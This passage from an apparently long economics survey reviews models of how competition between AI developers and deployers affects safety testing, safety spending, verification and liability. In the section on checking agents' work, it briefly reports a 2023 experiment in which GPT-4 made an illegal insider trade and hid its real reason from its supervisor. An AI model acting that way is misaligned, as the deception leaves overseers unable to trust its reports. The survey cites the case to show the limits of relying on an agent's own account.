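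Economists call this *preemption* and the resulting equality between the two positions *rent equalization*. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, derived this equality for two firms deciding when to adopt a technology. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, sets out their model. The cost of adopting falls over time, so both firms have a reason to wait. At very early dates it is better to be the follower, because the follower adopts later at a lower cost. After a certain date it is better to be the leader, because the leader has the market to itself for a while. Without a rival, a leader would pick the most profitable date in that later period. But each firm knows the other could adopt just before it, so the first adoption happens earlier, at the date when the two positions are worth the same.

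The invoice example is a very pure case of the incentive route, because firms compete away the rent of 30 by cutting testing time rather than by spending cash. The firm that launches first still collects its 30 in extra sales. Its losses from the skipped tests may take years to show up, and until then it could look rich enough to pay for any amount of checking.

The number of months of testing that firms skip equals the value of being first divided by what each skipped month costs them. If half of the harm from an undertested agent fell on outsiders, a skipped month would cost the firm only 2.5, and it would skip all 12 months. If courts made firms pay so much for mistakes that each skipped month cost 10, the leader would test for 9 months. The example may understate the problem because it holds the value of being first at 30, whereas launching earlier usually gives a firm the market to itself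 for longer and so is worth more.

The follower, however, tests for the full 12 months, so with only two firms, preemption shortens just one firm's tests. With three firms, there can also be a race for second place. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, show that this race can become so intense that the second launch comes very early. To have the market to itself, a firm would need to launch even earlier, at a higher cost. If a market with one seller is not much more profitable than a market with two, no firm will do that, and two firms launch at the same moment. Researchers who see rivals launch close together often infer that they are learning from each other, but the paper shows that preemption alone can produce the same pattern. So we can't infer from a cluster of AI releases alone whether firms cut their tests in response to each other.

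Firms can sometimes avoid preemption. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from going first is small enough, two firms may both wait and adopt together at a late date. According to Steg, this is possible when adopting together late is at least as profitable as going first at any earlier date, since neither firm then has a reason to adopt early. The firms don't need a contract, but each must expect the other to wait.

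Preemption also requires a believable threat to go earlier. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler describe work by the economist David Mills, who found that firms can keep nearly a monopolist's profit if such threats are costly, for instance because investment takes place in separate steps. Building a frontier model does take place in costly steps, such as buying chips and training the model, and no firm can bring these forward at a day's notice. But once two firms have finished models and only the tests remain, either can launch tomorrow at no extra expense. If so, preemption would threaten testing more than any earlier stage of development. (This is an inference. None of these timing models has a separate testing stage.)

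### How long a lead in AI lasts

Frontier AI may be more like a tug-of-war or an iterated incumbency contest, depending on whether leads build up or wear off. AI firms say they expect that an early advantage could compound, but this is weak evidence because they have an interest in telling investors so.

Theory gives some support to the idea that small leads can last. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that, under some conditions, a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can deter all its rivals. This happens when a firm that is behind has to catch up before it can take the lead, because the leader can then always stay ahead and the others may as well not try. In AI, a new training method might let a trailing firm jump straight into the lead, whereas a shortage of chips would not.

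*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, gives the most detailed comparison of the arguments for lasting leads and for diffusion. It models two rival economies with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can fully replace human labour. The argument for lasting leads is that better AI helps to build still better AI, and that wide use produces data for improving the technology and income to buy more hardware. The argument for diffusion is that early advantages erode as rivals invest and imitate, as they have with earlier technologies.

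Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. In the rest the gap tended to widen, and in 39 to 62 percent of all runs, depending on the scenario, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Lengthening the initial head start from 3 months to 24 made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. Whether being ahead helped the leader extend its lead therefore mattered more than the length of the initial head start.

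These percentages are a poor guide to how likely a lasting lead is, because they depend heavily on Sytsma's assumptions. In 96 percent of the runs that ended with a hundredfold gap, Sytsma had assumed that a lead in technology speeds up its own growth. Theिम simulations drew the strength of this effect evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so more than 60 percent of the draws made technology leads self-reinforcing from the start. Sytsma presents the results as a map of possibilities, not a forecast. They also concern whole economies, and firms probably lose their leads faster than countries do, because a leading firm's engineers can move to a rival and its customers can switch supplier.

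Some of the evidence behind Sytsma's assumptions is also useful for judging firms. Building a semiconductor plant takes between 2.5 and 6.5 years, and a data centre between 1.25 and 5.5 years, so a rival that lacks hardware can't catch up quickly even if it learns the leader's methods. Knowledge spreads faster, but still gradually. Economists commonly assume that research results lose about 15 percent of their value each year, and even at the fastest rate of catching up that Sytsma allows, a technology gap takes over two years to halve. But these rates come from older technologies, and Sytsma tries four values for the length of an AI lead instead of estimating one.

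Evidence from consumer markets also suggests that early leads last. Hinnosaar cites a survey which found that brands that entered earlier had larger market shares in many mature industries, including drugs and semiconductors. In packaged consumer goods, the order of entry was enough to determine the ranking of market shares in most cities. Nokia and Kodak are counterexamples, though one can always find famous firms that fell. We can't learn from either kind of evidence how many months pass before a rival matches a new AI model, or how many customers then leave.

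Some parts of an AI firm's lead may well last longer than others. Rivals may match a model's abilities soon after its release, while the leader's data centres and business contracts give it an advantage for years. If so, competition over model quality resembles the iterated incumbency contest and uses up most of the rent at stake, but the firms with the most hardware still keep some profit.

A firm can hold the lead for years without earning anything from it. Riordan and Salant (1994) studied two firms that repeatedly choose when to adopt better technology and then compete on price. In equilibrium, one firm makes every adoption, and the total value of its profits is zero. The result may not hold under other forms of competition, such as when firms compete on how much they produce. So even if one AI firm had the best model year after year, we would need to see its profits before concluding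 that it could easily afford more safety work.

A shorter lead can also leave firms with more time for testing but less money. If rivals match each new invoice agent within weeks and customers switch freely, being first might be worth only 3. If each skipped month of testing costs 5, the leader would then cut its tests by about 18 days instead of six months. But when a race repeats, such short leads also tend to use up profits. Testing time and profits are both at risk if rivals catch up quickly but customers stay with whichever firm signed them first. A lead of a few weeks could then bring in years of revenue, so firms would give up a lot of testing to get it, and each new group of customers would start the race again.

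## Developers that divide their resources between speed and safety

In the contests described so far, firms choose how much to spend or when to launch, and we have to infer the effect on safety. Other models let each developer choose how safe to be. Most of these concern disasters that would hit every firm, rather than errors like an invoice agent's wrong payments. In all of them, racing makes developers less careful, but the models differ on whether more money would make developers more careful and whether a race between two firms is safer than a race between ten.

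### The race to the bottom

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early model of the trade-off between speed and safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

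A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and that all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. On the other hand, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

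s = µ/(en)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and cause a disaster half the time. Five teams cause one 80 percent of the time. If e falls to 0.5, the risk disappears with two teams and is 60 percent with five.

The risk is high when µ is low, because teams then differ little in capability, so a small cut in safety can decide who wins. This is the steep slope that Dafoe associates with competitive pressure.

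Knowing more about each other can make the teams less safe. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, both choose full safety and the risk is zero if they know nothing about capabilities. The risk is 33 percent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both capabilities are public. In the public case the more capable team always wins, but its safety can be no greater than its lead divided by e, or the second team would try to overtake it. In the all-pay auction, a head start gave the leader a profit equal to it. Here the leader uses its head start to be safer, so its safety falls to zero if a rival draws level.

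The teams in this model never run short of money, because safety only slows them down in the race. The model therefore covers only how competition affects teams' incentives to prioritize safety.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied the argument to AI companies. As with the three invoice firms, a company that tests less to save time pushes its rivals to do the same. Askell and colleagues suggest that this could go on until winning is "barely of net positive value" even for the winner. Posner assumed that firms would spend money until the expected profit was gone, whereas here they use up the prize by accepting danger.

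According to a footnote in the paper, a company might even win with a system it considers worse than no system at all, as long as it thinks a rival's would have been worse still.

Drug companies also gain from being first to market, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. More of a drug company's safety spending is therefore required, which limits how far competition can reduce it. Askell and colleagues expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who didn't buy it.

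The argument also holds only if being first brings a real advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that companies that enter a market later often do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. They present their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios, not a prediction.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm no matter which one caused it.

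When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of the pool into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and the *conditional risk*, the probability of doom once someone achieves AGI, goes up. Each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI as long as the number of firms is below a critical value; above that value each expects to lose, but all of them still race.

In a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's school of public policy, Dziuda explained that a firm that stays out of the AI race would suffer from a catastrophe just as much as the others, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while investing heavily in the technology. Tan's *The Suicide Region* addresses the same puzzle for the United States and China, which are speeding up investment even though standard investment theory predicts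 delay at this level of uncertainty.

If every firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. The conditional risk falls if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but rises if there are more.

An example that is much simpler than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model has a similar cutoff. Suppose the first firm to reach AGI gains 100 if all goes well, and a disaster costs every firm 100. If the winning firm put 25 percent of its resources into speed and the rest into safety, the risk of disaster is 25 percent, and so on for other shares. Firms choose the split once, and they discount the future at 10 percent a year. "Scarce" resources would produce AGI in ten years on average if a single firm put all of its resources into speed, and "plentiful" resources would do it in one. The last column gives what a firm expects from the arrival of AGI, before anyone knows who has won.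 (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Firms | Risk if resources are scarce | Risk if resources are plentiful | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm (scarce) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 14.5% | +55 |
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | +14 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.2% | −12 |

With three firms, each has a one-third share of a 75 percent chance of winning 100, which is worth 25. Each also has a 25 percent chance of losing 100, which cancels out the expected gain, so the critical number is three. With five firms, each expects to lose 12 when AGI arrives. A firm that dropped out would expect to lose 27 instead, because it would give up its chance of the prize and still face the disaster. Dropping out would delay AGI slightly, but not enough to be worthwhile.

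When a firm moves resources from speed to safety, the race is more likely to continue for another month without a winner. How much this matters to the firm depends on what it expects from the rest of the race. With two firms, the race is likely to end well for each on average, and if both have more resources, that good result will come sooner. Each firm then has less reason to hurry and can put a larger share into safety. With five firms, the race will end badly for each on average, and extra resources bring the bad result closer. Winning quickly becomes more attractive by comparison, so the firms put a larger share into speed.

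The same example can separate the incentive route from the budget route. Suppose a firm could reach AGI in four months if it put all its resources into speed. Without a rival, it accepts a risk of 10 percent. If a second firm with equal resources joins, each accepts a risk of 20.6 percent. If each firm's resources are then halved, so that together they have what the first firm started with, the risk rises to 21.0 percent. Almost all of the increase comes from having a rival rather than from having less money. Other numbers would give a different split, but competition can make firms much less safe even when the budget route contributes little.

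The example also assumes that risk depends on the *share* of resources a firm gives to safety. If adequate tests instead cost a fixed sum regardless of the firm's size, extra money would lower the risk in more cases.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result is the closest thing to a formal test of whether competition makes AI less safe by reducing firms' budgets, and it supports that idea only when there are few firms. In that case, taking resources away from firms raises the conditional risk. With many firms, having fewer resources would make them safer. However, the total pool of resources in the model is fixed, so the model can't be used to test whether a race leaves firms with less money in the first place. Firms in the model also choose the split between speed and safety only once, as Gan points out, whereas a real firm could move staff back to safety after a rival has a setback.

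### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study firms that buy compute at a market price. These firms decide how much to spend in total as well as how to divide the money between speed and safety. A fall in the price of compute is like a bigger budget, since the same money buys more tests and more training.

In their model, a firm's performance p and safety s are

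p = B × (compute for performance)^β

s = A × (compute for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the firm is, and s is the odds that it does not cause a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to compute, while θ measures how much harder safety is to achieve as a system becomes more capable. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, as in the raffle.

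When the firms are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. Suppose that α and β are both one half, so the threshold is θ = 1, and that a firm starts with a 10 percent risk of disaster. A higher price then leads it to halve its spending on both speed and safety. If θ is 2, its system becomes so much weaker that this outweighs the reduced safety effort, and the risk falls to about 7 percent. If θ is one half, the risk rises to about 12 percent.

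In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, whether more resources help depends on the number of firms. In Jensen and colleagues' model, it depends on whether safety improves enough with added compute to keep pace with growing capability. On this point, Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which larger language models improved at similar rates in helpfulness and harmlessness. That is weak evidence about the much more capable systems for which disaster is a serious possibility.

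Jensen and colleagues also consider a subsidy for only one firm's compute. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the firm uses some of the extra compute to race harder. But if the subsidy is large enough, the rival can't compete, and the subsidized firm spends heavily on safety. As its compute becomes almost free, the probability of a disaster falls towards zero. This fits the earlier result that a leader with a secure lead keeps some of its rent. Here the firm has a reason to spend that rent on safety, because it would lose the prize in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues caution that the result may not hold if better performance is valuable in itself. This caution applies to AI firms, which earn more from better models even when no rival is close.

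A subsidy often does not work best when it goes to the more careful of two firms. If that firm is more careful only because it fears disaster more, its reckless rival may respond to the subsidy by cutting back on safety to keep up, and the careful firm may be unable to make up for this. Under many of the assumptions Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidizing the reckless firm was better, because that firm was then under less pressure to race and the careful firm did not sacrifice as much safety to catch up. They found these results by solving the model on a computer for many sets of assumptions but did not prove them, so there may be exceptions.

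### How one reckless firm sets the standard

Firms with very different attitudes to risk can end up equally reckless. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each decide how tightly to restrict their own technology. Looser restrictions make a technology stronger and therefore more likely to win. But if any player passes an unknown danger point, all of them suffer a catastrophe.

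Only the player with the loosest restrictions adds to the danger. Any other player could relax its restrictions to the same level and improve its chance of winning at no extra risk. In any equilibrium where players choose definite levels, they therefore all choose the same one. A player gains nothing by being careful alone, because a catastrophe caused by another player would destroy it anyway.

The player that values winning most then determines how safe everyone is. If that player doesn't want to loosen its restrictions further, no other player does either. So in this model, replacing a cautious AI firm's managers with even more cautious people would change nothing.

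Players can be extremely reckless even when they fear a catastrophe far more than they want to win. The table shows the probability of a catastrophe in the safest equilibrium, calculated with Polborn's formula. It assumes that a player would gain a tenth as much from winning as it would lose in a catastrophe, and that the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen.

| Players | Decisiveness of 3 | Decisiveness of 30 |
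|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

There is always another equilibrium in which everyone abandons all restrictions, since no player can then reduce the danger by being careful alone.

According to the table, the danger is greatest with two players. But in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, which Polborn co-wrote a year later, adding firms makes things worse. The models differ in who faces the extra danger when one firm cuts corners. In Polborn's earlier model, a player that goes beyond the others endangers itself whether or not it wins. That danger hardly changes with the number of rivals, but the benefit shrinks as rivals are added. In a raffle, one percent more strength raises a player's chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point with two players, and by less than a tenth of a point with ten. In Armstrong and colleagues'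 model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A team with nine rivals will probably lose, so it runs little risk by cutting its safety.

For AI, either assumption could be right. Polborn assumes that a badly tested model can do harm even if it never leads the market, and that may be so. But Polborn also assumes that all firms share a single danger point, so ten equally lax firms are no more dangerous than one. If each firm's system could fail in its own way, every additional firm would add to the risk, and the case for many competitors would be weaker.

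Loosening restrictions costs nothing in this model, so it doesn't capture how competition could use up money for safety. Polborn notes that if developing a stronger technology were expensive, a sufficiently decisive contest would no longer always make players as reckless as possible. Players with much less to gain might also stay behind the most eager ones.

### Why three laboratories might take 18 months instead of 69

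In Gan's model, three competing laboratories make as much progress in 18 months as they would in 69 months under a common rule. Gan explains this with a *hurdle*, which is how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept the delay. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. For small risks, this is nearly the same as the probability of catastrophe.

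A laboratory that arrives a month earlier gains 0.25 percent from getting its reward sooner and about 2.5 percent from a better chance of winning the commercial prize, or about 2.75 percent in total. When the three laboratories are alike, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, so it will delay for a month only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by about three times 2.75 percent, or 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, all three arrive together and count the whole danger. None gains on the others, so they accept the delay if it lowers the hazard by just 0.25 percent.

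Gan divides the racing hurdle of 8.3 percent a month into three parts. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points, the *hazard externality* (each laboratory's neglect of the danger it creates for the others) for 0.50, and discounting (the preference for an earlier reward) for 0.25.

The next table compares the race with three alternatives for the case where racing carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The 37 months in its second row come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the research share.

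| | Compute for capability research | Months taken | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the probability of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would cut, which suggests that the contest is responsible for 91 percent of the difference. But removing the hazard externality first lowers the probability from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6, which makes the contest responsible for 39 percent. The order matters because a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger acts as if all its private reasons for hurrying were three times as strong, so each force magnifies the other. Gan averages the two orders and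 gets 65 percent.

The average falls to 44 percent if racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. In that case, the hazard externality accounts for more of the difference than the contest does.

These shares depend heavily on an assumption about how fast the laboratories race. Gan assumes that they devote 50 percent of compute to capability research, then sets the contest sensitivity (how much a head start improves the odds of winning) so that 50 percent is their best choice. At that value, a laboratory a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win the prize 55 percent of the time. Gan did not use data on real AI markets to set the sensitivity. In the model, discounting and the hazard externality together explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent, and the contest accounts for the rest.

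The share attributed to the contest is therefore partly whatever the other factors in the model leave unexplained. If laboratories hurry because their founders expect AI to cure diseases, or because they think the danger is much smaller than 75 percent, Gan's method would count that as an effect of the contest. Gan recognizes that the contest's share of the hurdle follows largely from the assumed research share. Still, the comparison shows that, within the model, discounting and the hazard externality are far too weak to explain such a fast race.

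The method stops working if racing carries less than about a 12 percent probability of catastrophe. Below that level, no value of the contest sensitivity leads laboratories to choose 50 percent, because the other two forces alone would push them beyond it. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent. Those figures cover all possible futures, and Gan argues that the probability should be higher in a full-speed race. Still, someone who puts the danger of such a race at around 10 percent can't use this model to estimate how much the contest matters.

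Each laboratory devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety, however hard it races. Compute keeps growing, so the safety teams get more chips, but they have too little time to use them before each new level of capability arrives. If every laboratory must raise its safety share to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe in a race falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but the laboratories respond by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit.

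Two laboratories would devote 11 percent of their compute to research and face a 53 percent probability of catastrophe, while four would devote 95 percent and face an 81 percent probability. Each laboratory keeps its own compute as others join, so this increase comes entirely from incentives and not from dividing resources among more firms.

### Whether customers or capability research should give up compute

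In a companion paper, Gan assumes that extra safety compute must come from either customers or capability research, and compares how much danger each source removes per unit of service that customers lose. Gan also assumes a single laboratory, under a regulator that limits both the loss of service and the delay.

Moving compute from customers to safety work reduces their service immediately but doesn't delay any new capabilities. Taking the compute from research slows capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but adds some danger because the laboratory spends longer at each level of capability. In the main scenario, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the added danger, and a unit of safety compute taken from research removes 25 percent more hazard than a unit taken from customers.

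Delay still harms customers, who have to wait for better models and possibly for more compute. Once capability research reaches its goal, the laboratory can use the research chips to serve customers, if the chips are suitable. If customers would get all of these chips at once, finishing early is so valuable to them that they should give up compute now so that research can continue. Delay matters little to them if they would get none of the chips, and research should then give up compute too. In the main scenario, taking compute from research does less harm than taking it from customers when the end of the race would raise the value of customers' services by less than 34 percent. This is the case when customers would receive less than 63.5 percent of all compute afterwards.

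| When the race ends | Rise in value of services to customers | Hazard removed per unit of lost service: from customers | Hazard removed per unit of lost service: from research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers get all the freed chips | 64% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Customers get none of them | 13% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The less harmful source of compute for safety also depends on how much safety the regulator wants. As customers give up more compute, each further unit hurts them more, so taking it from research becomes less harmful by comparison. If the regulator allows customers to lose about a third of their services during the race, instead of the 11.5 percent in the main scenario, research is the less harmful source whatever happens to the chips afterwards.

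Research is also the better place to take compute for safety from if it already uses more than about 64 percent of a laboratory's compute, because a small cut then causes little delay. The frontier laboratory whose accounts Gan read spends at least 73 percent of its compute budget on things other than serving paying customers, so it seems to be past that threshold. But the 73 percent may include safety work and internal use as well as capability research, so the laboratory could be closer to the threshold than it appears.

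Both calculations depend on how productive safety research is. If it produced less than about a sixth of what Gan assumes, slowing capability research would no longer be the better way to remove hazard, because the longer exposure at each capability level would outweigh the extra safety knowledge.

Gan's regulated laboratory has no competitors or expenses. A laboratory in a race would fall behind if it took compute for safety from research, and this is the disadvantage that drives the incentive route. If it took the compute from customers, its next model would arrive on time, but it would have less to sell and would need profits or investors to cover the lost revenue. (Gan's model has no prices, so this is an inference.) A racing laboratory would probably prefer to take the compute from customers, even where taking it from research would reduce danger more for the same loss of service. Its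 safety budget would then depend on how much revenue it could afford to lose, and a price war with its rivals could leave it unable to afford any loss.

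## Firms that deploy agents and must check their work

A company that uses an AI agent doesn't have to build one, but it does have to decide how far to trust it. Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an agent with writing a contract, because neither can cover every case. Developers train agents towards goals that they can only partly describe, so nobody can be sure what an agent is really optimizing. The deployer therefore has to check the agent's work, or accept the consequences of not checking. Whether competition squeezes the spending on checks depends a great deal on who pays for the agent's mistakes. (The amounts in this section are again illustrations.)

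### What a check costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task. The cost of automating a task falls as compute and knowledge grow, so twice the compute halves it. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

cost of verifying = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long a mistake takes to show. A programmer sees some errors within milliseconds, while an investor in new companies may wait years. Experts can often tell how something will turn out without waiting, but they charge more. If an expert with twice the experience takes half as long to check the work but charges three times as much per hour, the check costs 50 percent more.

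A firm automates a task when an agent does it more cheaply than a person. It checks the result only if the check costs less than its *verification budget*, meaning the most it is willing to pay, not the cash it has. The dangerous tasks are those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

Catalini and colleagues define the *measurability gap* as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If agents can cheaply do 70 percent of tasks and people can afford to check 50 percent, the gap is 20 percentage points. But agents may not be able to do some of the tasks that people can check. If only 35 percent of tasks are both cheap to automate and affordable to check, firms can hand agents another 35 percent that people can't afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that this last share drives the risk.

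Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen, partly because automation removes the work through which people learn to check. In their simplest model, experience settles at a level proportional to the time people spend on routine work and practice. If agents do two thirds of a clerk's routine work and nothing replaces it, the clerk's experience eventually falls by two thirds and each check costs three times as much. They cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the claim that automation removes the work people learn from, but it doesn't show that the remaining reviewers have become worse at their jobs.

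The formula probably overstates the cost of some checks. It multiplies the wage by the whole feedback time, on the grounds that whoever approves the work stays responsible until the outcome is known. But a clerk can compare an invoice with the purchase order in a minute, even if a wrong payment would take months to discover. Catalini and colleagues also accept that checking work can be far easier than doing it, as with a mathematical proof, and that better monitoring tools would lower the cost.

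A firm could use a second AI system to check the agent's work. If the agent makes 100 mistakes and an independent checker misses one in ten, 10 get through. If the two systems share most of their blind spots, 80 might get through, and the firm would still believe it had checked everything. Catalini and colleagues assume such shared errors are a large problem but don't measure them. The firm also can't rely on the agent's own account in place of a check. In a 2023 experiment that Catalini and colleagues cite, GPT-4 managed a simulated stock portfolio, made an illegal insider trade and hid the real reason for it from its supervisor.

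### Why a firm skips a check worth making

Suppose a company's agent makes a mistake on one invoice in a hundred when paying them, and each mistake does $300 of damage. The company bears $100 of this, and its suppliers and others bear $200. A clerk could catch every mistake by checking every invoice, at a cost of $2 per invoice.

Without the check, an average invoice causes $3 of damage, which is more than the check costs. But the company bears only $1 of that damage, so skipping the check leaves it $1 better off per invoice, while other people lose $2.

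The company wouldn't run the check even if it had more money, because it would still be paying $2 to avoid a loss of $1. If a court made it pay for all the damage, the check would save it $3. A tool that cut the cost of a check to 80 cents would also make the check worth running, without any change in the law. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to hire expert reviewers in fields such as health care, finance and defence, where failure is costly to the firm, and to leave much of the work unchecked where harm is diffuse and enforcement is weak.

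Competition makes it harder for a firm to keep its checks, because a rival that drops them can charge less, as in the earlier example of the $92 price. Catalini and colleagues argue that competitive markets systematically underprice verification, but they only sketch this argument and leave the full formal treatment to a later version. Their core model takes the verification budget as given and includes no rival firms.

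### Launching before the tests are done

A firm that intends to test its agent may still launch it first and discover any problems later. The preemption models described earlier had no separate testing stage, but *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes one. The firms it models are developers choosing when to release a technology, though a company deciding when to deploy an agent to customers faces much the same choice.

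In the model, two firms compete over two periods. Each firm's agent is either safe or unsafe, and nobody knows which. A firm can launch in the first period, which reveals whether its agent is safe, and withdraw the agent if it isn't. Or it can spend the first period on a *beta test*, a trial before general release, and launch in the second. A safe agent always passes the test, but an unsafe one may pass too. The two agents' risks are correlated because the firms build on similar AI models. A firm that launches first keeps more than half the market if its rival joins later.

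Suppose each agent has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe agent earns $100 million per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs that firm $450 million in compensation. Firms that launch together split both the profit and the compensation. A firm that launches first keeps 75 percent of the market, and tests catch every unsafe agent. The correlation is one half, which makes the chance that both agents are safe 72 percent. By Choi and colleagues' formulas, each firm then expects these profits, in millions of dollars:

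| | Rival launches at once | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Firm launches at once | 39 | 52 |
| Firm tests first | 26 | 44 |

A firm earns more by launching at once, whether or not its rival tests first. Both firms therefore launch without testing, and each expects to earn 39 instead of the 44 it would have earned if both had tested. The chance that at least one unsafe agent reaches customers rises from zero to 28 percent.

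A lone firm that launches an untested agent has an 80 percent chance of earning 100 and a 20 percent chance of losing 450, so it loses 10 on average in the first period. But if both agents are safe, the firm that went first later earns 75 instead of 50. The chance of this is 72 percent, so the extra 25 is worth 18 on average. Choi and colleagues prove that with perfect tests, both firms launch too early whenever the gain from going first is greater than the expected first-period loss.

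If the gain is more than half the loss but less than all of it, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Two firms that launch together share the market and therefore the loss, so each loses less by launching if its rival launches too. Both may test, or both may launch for fear of missing out, even though both would be better off testing.

Perfect tests don't prevent the race, because a firm that launches at once never uses them. The race gets worse when the agents are more similar. Going first would be worth 16 if the two risks were independent but 20 if they were identical, because then a firm with a safe agent would always face a safe rival.

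### Waiting for a rival to go first

When the risks are closely correlated, a firm can also learn about its own agent by watching its rival's. Choi and colleagues show that both firms may then hold back for too long.

Suppose the two agents are certain to be either both safe or both unsafe. Tests now catch only three quarters of unsafe agents, a firm that launches first keeps just 55 percent of the market, and compensation is 600. A firm that launches alone expects to earn 4. Its rival expects 36, because it learns from that launch, at no cost to itself, whether its own agent is safe. If both launch, they expect 20 each, and if both wait, they expect about 14 each. Each firm does better to wait whatever the other does, so both wait and expect about 14 each, less than the 20 they would expect if both launched.

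The firms lose business by waiting, but customers are safer. An early launch exposes customers to an unsafe agent 20 percent of the time. If both firms wait and test, an unsafe agent gets past at least one of the tests in about 9 percent of cases. Choi and colleagues call the delay "insufficient entry" because they judge it by the firms' joint profit. The delay might still be better for society if the firms would pay for only a small part of the harm from an unsafe agent.

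The race is the more likely of the two failures when going first brings a large advantage. Choi and colleagues find that, with that advantage held fixed, firms first race as the probability of danger rises, then wait too much, and finally reach a point where neither would launch early even if they cooperated. They derive this sequence for the case where compensation equals one period's profit. In that case, testing becomes an issue only when the agent is more likely to be unsafe than safe, so we can learn little about ordinary products from the exact thresholds.

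### How much liability is enough

It might seem that a firm should always pay for all the harm it causes. Choi and colleagues find that a single firm should instead pay

liability = harm × profit / (profit + benefit to consumers)

If a safe agent brings the firm 100 and its customers another 200, the firm receives a third of the total benefit. It should then bear only a third of the harm, because bearing more would make it more cautious than is good for society. If the harm is 1,350, the firm should bear 450.

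The race in the table above used this figure. So liability that would lead a single firm to the right decision doesn't stop two firms from launching too early, because it doesn't reduce the advantage of going first. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing that advantage, for example through public support for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Where that isn't enough, they think regulators may have to control deployment directly.

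Higher liability would also end the race in this example. If liability is above 490, both firms may test, and above 580 they certainly do. With perfect tests, the higher penalty has no downside, because a tested agent never causes harm. But if tests miss some unsafe agents, a penalty that high could keep worthwhile products off the market.

A firm must also be able to pay. If a race has left it with only 50, it can't lose more than 50 however large the award, and an untested launch earns it 70 on average in the first period instead of losing 10. Here a shortage of money would make a firm less careful by weakening the penalty, even if testing cost nothing. (This is an inference. Choi and colleagues' firms can always pay, and they choose when to launch but not how much to spend on safety.)

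### When accidents cost the deployer money

Competition looks better in Tsoy's model, where accidents hurt the deployers. A single AI provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each deployer over a fee. The deployers add their own safety work and compete for customers. Safety work here means collecting data and training the AI model further. It doesn't include having a clerk review each result.

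Each deployer wants the total amount of safety work on its model, including the provider's part, to reach

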